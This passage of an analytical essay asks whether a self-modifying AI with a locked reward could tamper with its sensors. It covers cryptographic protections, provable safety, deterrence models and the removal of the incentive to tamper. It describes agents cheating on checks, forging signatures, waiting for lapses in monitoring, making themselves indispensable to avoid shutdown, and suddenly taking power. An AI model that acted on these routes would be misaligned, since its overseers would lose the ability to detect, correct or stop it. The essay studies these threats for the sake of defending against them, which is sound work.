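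*A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) reports that safety has worsened in existing agents whether they modified their models, memories, tools or working methods. In one case, an agent that operates a computer through its screen completed 55.3% of unsafe tasks, up from 39.5%. According to the survey, it is an open question whether a system can stay safe through repeated changes without human involvement. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends standards that people can test independently of the rule the system is revising.

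Keeping the details of a check secret can also help. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that agents cheated more often when they could see the code that checked for invented tool results. A mind that can read all of its own code can't keep such a secret from itself.

### A home that its host cannot read

A mind may have better protection against other people than against itself. In 2021, Paul Christiano described how a digital person might stay in control of their surroundings even when an adversary owns the computer they run on. Each person would have a virtual home where they decide what they see and hear. They could accept or refuse messages, pause themselves, and visit worlds on other people's computers, leaving whenever they liked. The home would also have private storage and a way to check digital signatures.

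The host, whoever owns the computer, could normally read or change everything in the home. Christiano would prevent this with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works without changing its outputs. More precisely, if two programs of the same size give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell which one a scrambled version came from.

The scrambled program contains a secret key and acts as a controller for the person and the home. Each time the host wants to run them forward, the controller does the following:

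1. It checks its own signature on the encrypted record of their current state.
2. It decrypts the record.
3. It runs the person and the home for one step, using whatever input the host has supplied.
4. It encrypts and signs the new state, then gives it to the host along with any message that the person wants to send.

If the host changes the encrypted record, the signature check fails and the program won't run. This partly answers Edelman, who assumes the outer world can reach everything in the inner one. The host runs every step of the person's life but can't make a meaningful change to a memory, a baseline or a key. The person still can't be sure from the inside that they live in such a home, because an adversary with an unprotected copy of them could give that copy a false memory of moving in. Christiano therefore wants people to destroy their unprotected copies, though he can only hope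 they find them all.

Christiano describes the slowdown with present methods as closer to a factor of 10 billion than a factor of 10. At 10 billion, one second of experience would take about 317 years. He thinks a better design could do most of the computation with faster kinds of encryption and use the obfuscated program only to check the results. This might reduce the slowdown to a factor of 2, but he also considers 10,000 plausible. He expects most digital people will never use such a home and hopes they will have other reasons to feel safe.

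Even an affordable home could fail. Someone might break the cryptography, try trillions of inputs until one exposes a bug in the home's software, or persuade the person to hand over their own code.

Persuasion is especially dangerous because the host can save the person's state, try one argument, and go back to the saved state if it doesn't work. Suppose each new argument has an independent one-in-a-million chance of success. After a million attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is

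1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%.

The person would remember only the successful attempt.

### Keeping a person on one timeline

To stop this, Christiano adds a small piece of trusted hardware with a signing key and a counter. The hardware signs each input together with the counter's current number, then raises the counter by one. The home accepts an input only if the signature is valid and the number is the next in sequence.

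Suppose the home expects input 7,310, and the host uses that number to tell the person that a friend is ill. The person doesn't react as the host hoped, so the host restores the earlier state and tries to send a different message. The restored home still expects input 7,310, but the hardware is now at 7,311 and will never sign another message as 7,310. The host can replay the original message, but that only repeats what already happened.

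A person who wants to copy themselves can authorize a second piece of hardware for the copy. They could also avoid special hardware by having a trusted outsider sign every input, but each message would then take longer to arrive.

Christiano also describes a simpler device that holds two secrets and reveals only one of them. Before each step, the host must name 100 new devices for the next one. The home turns the input and this list into a string of 100 zeros and ones, and each digit determines which secret the host must get from the corresponding current device. If the host then tries a different input, at least one digit will almost certainly change, and the host would need both secrets from a device that reveals only one.

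Quantum computers might remove the need to trust any hardware. Christiano gives this idea at least an 85% chance of working, but says it needs further research. The approach would fail against a host with a quantum computer large enough to run the entire home. An adversary who already had an earlier copy of the person could also set up a separate timeline for that copy.

### Threats that remain

People who discussed the proposal with Christiano found several gaps. One pointed out that an attacker may not need to rewind the person. It could use the person's messages to train a model that imitates them, then practice its arguments on the model.

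Another compared retreating to the home with solitary confinement, because the host also controls the connection to everyone else. Somebody replied that two people in separate homes could talk as if they were in the same room and use their private keys to confirm each other's identity. But a hostile host could cut the connection, leaving the person to live alone or pause.

The host could also delete the person, and the rule that protects their timeline makes deletion harder to undo. A friend might have last month's backup, but the home would accept only the same signed inputs it received after that backup. If the host kept the only record of those inputs, the friend couldn't bring the backup up to date. Relaxing the rule for emergencies would mean trusting somebody to decide what counts as an emergency. One participant answered that the protection should discourage an adversary from running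 the person at all, and that not being run would be better than being run under coercion.

Another commenter suggested using a public ledger, a shared record that many computers keep adding to and that is hard to forge. The person could post a message and refuse to continue until the ledger showed it, followed by many later entries. An old copy of the ledger couldn't contain the new message, so the host would have to use the current one or use a great deal of computing power to fake it. This would give the person good evidence of the date, which they can't get from their own memory. They could also post a hash of their current state and look for similar posts from other copies. But identical copies would post the same hash, so the person couldn't tell how many were running.

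| Threat | Secure home | Signed sequence of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The host edits the person's memories | Prevents it | Adds nothing |
| The host restores an old state and tries a new message | Does not prevent it | Prevents it |
| The host invents a message from a friend | Reveals it if the friend signs all real messages | Adds nothing |
| The host blocks every message | Lets the person pause or live alone | Adds nothing |
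| The host deletes the person | Does not prevent it | Makes backups harder to use |
| The person falsifies their own senses | Does not prevent it | Does not prevent it |

Christiano's proposal therefore deals with threats from other people, not from oneself. For a mind with a locked reward, such a home could be an ideal delusion box, since the mind would control everything it saw and nobody outside could look in.

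The same technique could restrict the person if they agreed to it beforehand. Christiano mentions that people might deny themselves the ability to read their own code, to make persuasion less dangerous. They could also build the home so that it delivered signed camera images directly to the locked reward and rejected every request to change them. The mind would then be unable to edit the home. But a mistake in that rule would be very hard to correct, because the obfuscation would stop everyone else from editing it too.

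### What a digital person might be owed

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) propose tentative principles for a society that people share with digital minds. They say current AI training methods would be extremely unethical if used on humans, partly because these methods can involve deception and manipulation. They argue that this has to change as AI systems become more like people in morally relevant ways, but they don't set out a right to true observations.

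A right to authentic inputs could reasonably mean that nobody may secretly alter a person's senses or memories, and that the person can find out where each input came from. It couldn't guarantee that every input was true, since a camera that nobody has tampered with can still photograph a plastic plant that looks real.

Such a right should leave room for fiction. A digital person might want to spend a month in an invented city, just as other people read novels. The city's operator could attach a signed label to everything it sends, and the person's home could keep the label where the operator can't remove it. Someone who preferred to forget that the city was invented could ask a trustee to hold the label and bring them back on an agreed date. If the person had a locked reward, the reward would also need the label as an input, because otherwise an invented greenhouse could produce as much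 reward as a real one.

Bostrom and Shulman think that AIs capable of informed consent should not have to work without it, but they warn that consent isn't always enough to make a change acceptable, because designers could create minds that agree to almost anything. One of their safeguards is to let an earlier saved version of a person observe the effects of a mental change and approve or veto it. This is one of the few proposals here that would help people guard against themselves, since later edits can't affect a version in secure storage. The saved version would still need accurate information about what had happened since it was stored, from a source that the later version didn't control.

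This safeguard also conflicts with keeping a person on one timeline. A host that can wake an old version to ask its opinion may also be able to wake it for an interrogation. The person would need to authorize each review and decide in advance what should happen to the old version afterwards, since it might not want to be switched off again.

Privacy raises a similar conflict. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern what happens on any computer that could house a digital mind, including private ones, because somebody could imprison or abuse other minds there. They suggest a digital inspector that can see everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then erases its memories of the visit. Its code could be public so everyone could check how it works. A similar inspector could confirm that a locked reward was receiving real camera images without revealing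 anything else about the person's life.

Who holds the keys may matter most, since anyone who holds all of them can forge any input. One compromise would be to divide control among the person, the owners of the sensors and an independent trustee, and require any two of them to agree before anyone could replace a key or add a sensor. Two of them could still conspire against the third.

They would also need a verifier they all trusted. Bostrom and Shulman discuss a similar problem with AI systems that enforce treaties between rivals. If the less capable party designs the system and the more capable party inspects it, neither is likely to miss a trap set by the other. In the greenhouse, the owners could write the program that checks signatures, and the mind could examine it before agreeing to rely on it. This should be feasible because such a program can be quite simple.

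AI developers could offer a more modest version of these protections. A system that often encounters invented situations in training and testing has little reason to believe its developer's claim that something important is real. The developer could reserve one signing key for statements it promises are true, and never use that key in a test. The system would need a trustworthy tool to check the signature, and the developer could still deceive it by faking the tool's answer or training the system to accept another key. If the developer published the key and a dated record of every signed statement, with private details removed, outsiders could at least catch some broken promises.

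## Could a sufficiently capable mind get round every safeguard?

A developer's promise to sign only true statements means little once somebody else can forge the signature. The greenhouse's safeguards have similar weak points, because each assumes the mind can't do something. The mind may be unable to break the mathematics, reach the hardware or mislead its owners today, but it might manage all three after ten years of rewriting itself. Researchers disagree about whether defenses could improve as quickly.

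### What no mind can do

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that some safeguards could hold against any AI, because no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible. They want powerful AI to run only on hardware that requires a proof of safety first. The AI may write the proof itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A program of about 300 lines can check any proof in Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, so people would need to understand only that program and the rule they want the AI to obey. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk on the same proposal, Tegmark (2023) describes the aim as making harm impossible under the laws of physics.

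Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that safety requires proof. Gödel's completeness theorem states that any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since computers have a finite number of states, the two conclude that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AI may find.

This works for a machine that the axioms describe completely, but a description of a greenhouse always leaves something out. If it doesn't mention the bolts that hold the robot arms to the floor, it may be impossible to prove that the arms can't reach a camera, even though they can't. It is more dangerous for the description to include a bolt that has since rusted through, because a valid proof could then lead to the false conclusion that the arms can't reach the camera.

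The owners would like a proof that whenever the reward pays for bench 7, a living tomato plant stands there. Such a proof would need at least four assumptions:

- nobody can forge the camera's signature;
- nobody has interfered with the camera, its key or the scene in front of it;
- the verifier runs the approved program, and the people in charge act on its results;
- "living tomato plant" means the same thing in the program as it does to the owners.

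No mind can make the conclusion false while all four assumptions hold, so a capable mind would try to make one of them fail. If each assumption had an independent 5% chance of failing by accident within ten years, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95^4, or about 19%. An adversary could raise that chance by targeting the weakest assumption.

Tegmark and Omohundro list tamper detection and "provably valid sensors" among the unsolved problems. They would like a proof that a device can detect every physically possible attack, perhaps using sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and electric and magnetic fields. Since someone might hack a single camera, they suggest checking several sensors against one another. The eventual aim is extremely high confidence in the state of a physical system, which is a more modest goal than proof and probably a more realistic one.

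They also accept that an adversary with enough energy can probably destroy any hardware. Erasing a captured camera's key would at least stop the camera from signing false images. A mind that triggered the erasure on purpose would gain nothing as long as missing images earn no reward.

### Which assumptions intelligence can weaken

Greater intelligence threatens all four assumptions, but in different ways.

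| Assumption | How a more capable mind might weaken it | What would still limit the mind |
|---|---|---|
| The mathematics is hard | It finds a faster way to forge signatures | Codes with security proofs that hold for any amount of computing power |
| The owners control the hardware | It makes better tools, waits for a lapse or talks a guard into helping | Distance, energy and the speed of light |
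| The verifier is honest | It finds a bug or manipulates the staff | A proof that a short program does what it should |
| The interpretation stays fixed | It learns new concepts or finds cases that the definition doesn't cover | Nothing obvious |

Keeping the hardware under control and the verifier honest depends partly on people. Tegmark and Omohundro think a powerful AI could probably manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they consider it risky to give a small group too much power. Secure hardware could take over some of the staff's duties, but it couldn't decide whether a dormant plant should count as living.

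An upgrade to the world model can raise that question even if the mind has no wish to cheat. This is especially likely when the reward is based on the mind's beliefs.

### How the mathematics fared in 2026

Tegmark and Omohundro's principle does not protect ordinary digital signatures, because nobody has proved that forging them is hard. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is easy to solve. AI systems are now also trying to break signature schemes, which people trust mainly because experts have tried for years and failed.

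Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a candidate signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. CyberScoop reports that the attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. Halving a scheme's key strength reduces the work needed to break it by far more than half. If breaking a scheme takes 2^128 steps, a million computers each performing a billion steps a second would need about 10^16 years. At half the strength, they would need 2^64 steps, or about five hours. The discovery affected no systems in use.

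On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography with results from an unreleased Claude model. A lattice is a grid of points in many dimensions, and lattice-based schemes rely on problems that seem hard even for quantum computers. Structured lattices have extra algebraic patterns that make a scheme more efficient. One paper gives a quantum algorithm that, at very large sizes, solves certain structured-lattice problems much faster than earlier methods. Two American standards, ML-DSA for digital signatures and ML-KEM for setting up shared keys, depend on problems of this kind.

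An algorithm can be faster at very large sizes and still be useless at practical ones. Suppose the old method of breaking a scheme of size *n* takes 2^*n* steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)^4). At *n* = 256, the old method needs 2^256 steps and the new one needs 2^4096. Both need the same number of steps at *n* = 65,536, and the new method is faster only beyond that size.

In the real case, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, similarly judged that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not come close to breaking the smallest versions of the two standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026). The new algorithm gains its advantage as the individual blocks of a structured lattice grow, but both standards keep those blocks at size 256 and become stronger by using more of them.

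Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that the panel was less relaxed about the future. The panel expects improvements to the attack soon, and the main question is whether they could make the actual standards easier to break. Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured ones, according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). IT-Administrator mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are.

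Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, points out that weakening a mathematical assumption does not necessarily break a system that relies on it. Cryptographers also plan for their algorithms to become obsolete. That is reassuring if they discover a weakness in time to replace the algorithm.

Older signature schemes are the more pressing concern, and most devices still use them. On December 2, American security agencies disclosed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but called for faster upgrades. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) stresses that people were confusing these unpublished discoveries with the lattice papers. In *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin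 infers from the official advice that some elliptic curves, which many signature schemes use, are no longer strong enough. Other curves still seem acceptable, as does the older RSA method with keys of at least 3,072 bits. Bellovin calls this reading tea leaves, since the agencies gave no details.

After assessing Anthropic's results, the American standards agency said on December 3 that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, and urged organizations to move to them faster (NIST, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that the agency will also reassess how long the older algorithms can last and publish a faster timetable for retiring them. NIST has not yet given new dates. Under the timetable it issued in October, it will discourage RSA and the common elliptic-curve signatures after 2030 and disallow them after 2035 (The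 Vanguard USA, *NIST IR 8547 sets the timeline for retiring RSA*, 2026). Past changes of this kind have taken 10 to 20 years.

### Keys that have to last for decades

Suppose the greenhouse's owners install a camera in 2026 with an elliptic-curve key built into its chip, and expect it to last 30 years. Even under the October timetable, the camera would use a disallowed scheme for its last 21 years. MeriTalk's *NSA Urges Immediate Post-Quantum Acceleration for National Security Systems* reports the National Security Agency's warning that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. The agency advised operators of national security systems to prioritize these components and plan to replace hardware where necessary. The greenhouse's cameras have the same problem, although less is at stake.

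Much of the public advice concerns secrets that an adversary could record now and decrypt later. With signatures, the risk is forgery. Breaking the scheme in 2046 would not change a correct answer that the verifier received to a fresh challenge in 2026, but once the mind can forge signatures, it can answer every new challenge itself. If the manufacturer signs firmware with the same kind of scheme, the mind can also install its own software on the cameras. It could forge old records too, but the owners' stored hash of the archive would expose the forgeries.

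The owners could give each camera two keys that rely on different mathematics and accept an image only if both signatures are valid. One key could use ML-DSA and the other SLH-DSA, a standard built from hash functions. Biometric Update's *Anthropic's findings leave digital identity's post-quantum transition on track* notes that the lattice attack does not affect SLH-DSA. If each scheme had an independent 10% chance of failing within 30 years, the chance of both failing would be 1%. But the failures may be less independent if the same very capable mind is trying to break both schemes.

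The panel also recommends building systems so that people can replace a weak scheme quickly, which NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) calls crypto agility. This would help the greenhouse, but a camera that accepts a new key also gives the mind a new target. If the camera checks the replacement order with the scheme that has just failed, the mind can forge the order. The owners should protect such orders with their most conservative signature scheme, and perhaps also require somebody to press a button on the camera.

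For some sensors, the owners could avoid relying on hard mathematical problems altogether. Let *p* be a large prime, and suppose the camera and the verifier share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, which they use only once. The camera sends a message *m* with the tag

*t* = *am* + *b* (mod *p*).

The mind sees *m* and *t* and wants to send a different message. For each possible tag on the new message, exactly one choice of *a* and *b* produces both that tag and *t*, so all the tags are equally likely. Its best guess succeeds with probability 1/*p*, however intelligent it is.

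With *p* around 2^128, a version of this code for long messages could protect a whole image with a chance of forgery below 1 in 10^30. Each image would use up 32 bytes of secret numbers, so 30 years of images at one a second would need about 30 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The camera and the verifier would each hold a card with the same numbers. This is the sort of guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind, but it covers only the message. As with any shared key, the verifier could forge images too, and so could the mind if it copied either card. Using this code would remove the need to trust a mathematical assumption, but the owners would have to guard both cards for 30 years.

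The secrecy around the December discoveries also shows a limit of official advice. AI companies told the government what their systems had found, but a greenhouse mind that discovered how to forge signatures would have little reason to tell anyone. The owners therefore can't wait for public evidence that an old scheme is broken before replacing it.

### Could the defenders keep up?

Paul Christiano, discussing the idea of hiding a cryptographic tag in a diamond, thought it quite plausible that people could harden sensors even against wildly superhuman attackers. He also called the scenario "insane-feeling" and did not think anyone could rely on such defenses in the worst case.

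ARC's essay on distinguishing mechanisms describes advantages defenders might have. They can install many redundant sensors and pay people to look for ways to fool the sensors. They could also use AI to design and test the sensors, so they would not have to outwit the attacker alone. It is hard to imagine a successful human rebellion in the modern world that left no trace, and large-scale tampering might be just as hard to hide.

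The owners would also have an easier question to answer, because they only need to judge whether a particular record could be the result of tampering, not whether all 40 plants are alive. They can withhold the reward if the record contains anything suspicious that the mind could have avoided, such as an unexplained arm movement near a scale. Under this rule, an honest mind would sometimes lose its reward, but a dishonest one would have to produce a record with nothing odd in it.

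Many of the more frightening plans involve building another agent to do the tampering. ARC suggests that people could watch for this delegation and ask friendly systems to help defend the sensors. The greenhouse's owners might therefore forbid the mind from starting any program they had not inspected, though that would be harder to enforce on a mind that rewrites its own software every day.

Everitt and colleagues are more pessimistic. They don't expect isolating or encrypting the reward process to work indefinitely as agents become more capable, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. They don't try to prove this. Their view is compatible with Christiano's remark, since a few defenses might survive even if most failed.

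The disagreement partly depends on who improves faster. The greenhouse mind could upgrade itself overnight, while its owners might need months to buy and install new sensors. Other AI systems could close that gap, but only if they are capable enough and willing to help. The owners would then have to trust those systems' inputs and motives too.

Christiano worries that even the meaning of "sensor" may be unclear. Suppose a trained greenhouse mind has learned to care about "what the sensor shows". This could mean the light reaching the lens, the image the camera signs, or the number in the verifier's log. As with Cohen's magic box, all three would have agreed during honest training, so the mind could have learned to care about any of them. If it cares about the log, stronger cameras won't change its goal. The ARC essay points out that if a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset, a successful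 AI rebellion could erase all the evidence against it. No sensor could then detect the tampering. Christiano expects still deeper ambiguities in practice.

Christiano's other worry is that a world would be unstable if its most capable AI systems all wanted to tamper with their sensors and only physical force prevented them. A mistaken assumption or an outside shock could upset the balance. For example, if storms, strikes and other accidents had a 1% chance each year of leaving the greenhouse's alarms unattended for long enough, the chance of at least one such lapse in 50 years would be about 39%, and a patient mind could wait for it. He describes this worry as a vague unease that careful study of the risks might remove.

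Repeated repairs could make the problem harder to see. Each time the owners catch the mind tampering, they fix the weakness it used, and the methods that remain are the ones they don't know how to detect. The ARC essay warns that AI systems might work well for a long time while people make such repairs, and then suddenly take power from them. A long record without incidents would therefore be weak evidence that the mind had no way left to tamper.

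### When tampering stops being worthwhile

Owners who can't make tampering impossible may still be able to make it a bad bargain. The model below is only an illustration with invented numbers. Honest work earns the mind *V* points and costs it *c* in effort, while tampering earns *W* and costs *f*. If the owners catch the mind, it loses the *W* points and pays a further penalty, *L*. Let *d* be the chance that they catch it. Honest work is worth *V* − *c*, and tampering is worth

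(1 − *d*)*W* − *dL* − *f*.

Tampering therefore pays only if

*d* < (*W* − *V* + *c* − *f*) / (*W* + *L*).

Suppose *V* = 100, *W* = 150, *c* = 10, *f* = 2 and *L* = 0. The threshold is 58/150, or about 39%, so the owners can deter the mind if they catch tampering more often than that. The table shows what happens if one of these numbers changes.

| Change | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Tampering costs 60 | 0% |
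| Tampering costs 40 | 13% |
| Tampering costs nothing | 40% |
| The penalty is 450 | 10% |
| A cap limits the reward for tampering to 100 | 8% |

As the mind gets better at tampering, the effort this takes falls from 40 to 2, and the owners have to catch it three times as often. Further drops make little difference, because the required catch rate can't rise above 40%. But the same skills would probably also make the mind harder to catch.

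Capping the reward at what a greenhouse full of living plants would earn helps more than the large penalty does in this example, and it does no harm to an honest mind. The 450-point penalty can punish an honest mind by mistake. If the detector raises a false alarm about honest work 2% of the time, and each false alarm takes away the 100 points and imposes the penalty, an honest mind loses an average of 11 points. That would be hard to justify if the mind were a digital person.

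Detection deters tampering only if someone can respond. Let *r* be the chance that the owners act on an alarm. To deter tampering in the original example, they need *d* × *r* to be above 39%. If they respond half the time, they have to detect about 77% of tampering. If they respond less than 39% of the time, even a perfect detector isn't enough. If they never respond, the mind gets 148 points for tampering and 90 for honesty. The mind might prevent a response by locking the doors. It might also make itself indispensable, since owners who feed a town from the greenhouse may hesitate to shut the mind down in winter.

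The owners can also be wrong to rely on a high average detection rate. If they catch 60% of tampering by day and 20% at night, the average is 40%, just above the threshold, but the mind can choose to tamper at night. To deter it, they have to keep the rate above the threshold whenever it could tamper.

Tegmark and Omohundro point out that devices that disable themselves when attacked reduce what an attacker can gain, which in this model means lowering *W*. The owners can therefore discourage some attacks without catching anyone. But the model assumes a mind that weighs gains against losses and has some idea of the odds, so it doesn't apply to a mind that falsifies its camera images through an accidental edit.

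### Preventing tampering or removing the wish

Everitt and colleagues would prefer to design agents that have no reason to tamper. Extra intelligence helps an agent find better ways to reach its goals, so it should not make tampering attractive if tampering serves none of those goals. In the deterrence model, this is like setting *W* to zero, which makes the threshold negative, so the agent does better by being honest even if nobody is watching.

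They describe two general ways to do this. An agent can judge the future by its present reward function or world model, as the agent in claim 9 does. Or it can pursue something it can't influence, such as the reward its designers originally intended. It would treat their feedback as evidence about that reward, so corrupting the feedback would only leave it less informed. In one version, the agent estimates what feedback people would have given if it had followed a policy known to be safe. These calculations can require a lot of computing power, and the agent may ignore a genuine correction if it wrongly decides that the correction contains no new information.

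For their results, Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed task, clearly defined channels for actions and observations, and a reward function and world model that affect the world only through the agent's actions. They don't address side effects or how to choose a good reward, and they call for experiments to check that practical versions work. The assumption about channels is especially doubtful for a mind that redesigns its own senses, so removing the wish to tamper is not clearly more secure than hardening the sensors, though it fails in different circumstances.

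| What goes wrong | Does hardening help? | Does removing the wish help? |
|---|---|---|
| A competitor sends false images | Yes | No, although the mind may help to find them |
| The mind learns to forge signatures | No | Yes, because it has no reason to use the skill |
| An edit gives the mind a new wish to tamper | Yes, while the defenses last | No |
| The mind builds a helper that wants to tamper | Yes, while the defenses last | Not reliably |
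| The owners' definition of a living plant is wrong | No | No |

The ARC essay notes that a mind can always take a simple action that could lead to tampering: building an agent that tries to tamper. Even a well-meaning mind might build such a helper by accident while looking for a better irrigation program.

The chance that both approaches fail is the chance that the mind ends up wanting to tamper, multiplied by the chance that it then defeats the defenses. The owners can't rely on tests against ordinary attackers for the second figure, because a very capable mind may defeat the defenses much more often. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mind ends up wanting to tamper. If it defeats the defenses 20% of the time, as ordinary attackers do in tests, the chance of disaster is 2%. If it succeeds 60% of the time, the chance is 6%.

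Strong defenses can hide the fact that a mind still wants to tamper with its senses. If the cameras have shown no tampering for ten years, the mind may be content, or it may have concluded that it would be caught. The owners can learn a little from failed attempts, since a mind that keeps testing the alarms probably wants something they protect. A more capable mind would avoid testing them until it expected to succeed, so the owners would also need to study its motives directly while they could still switch it off.
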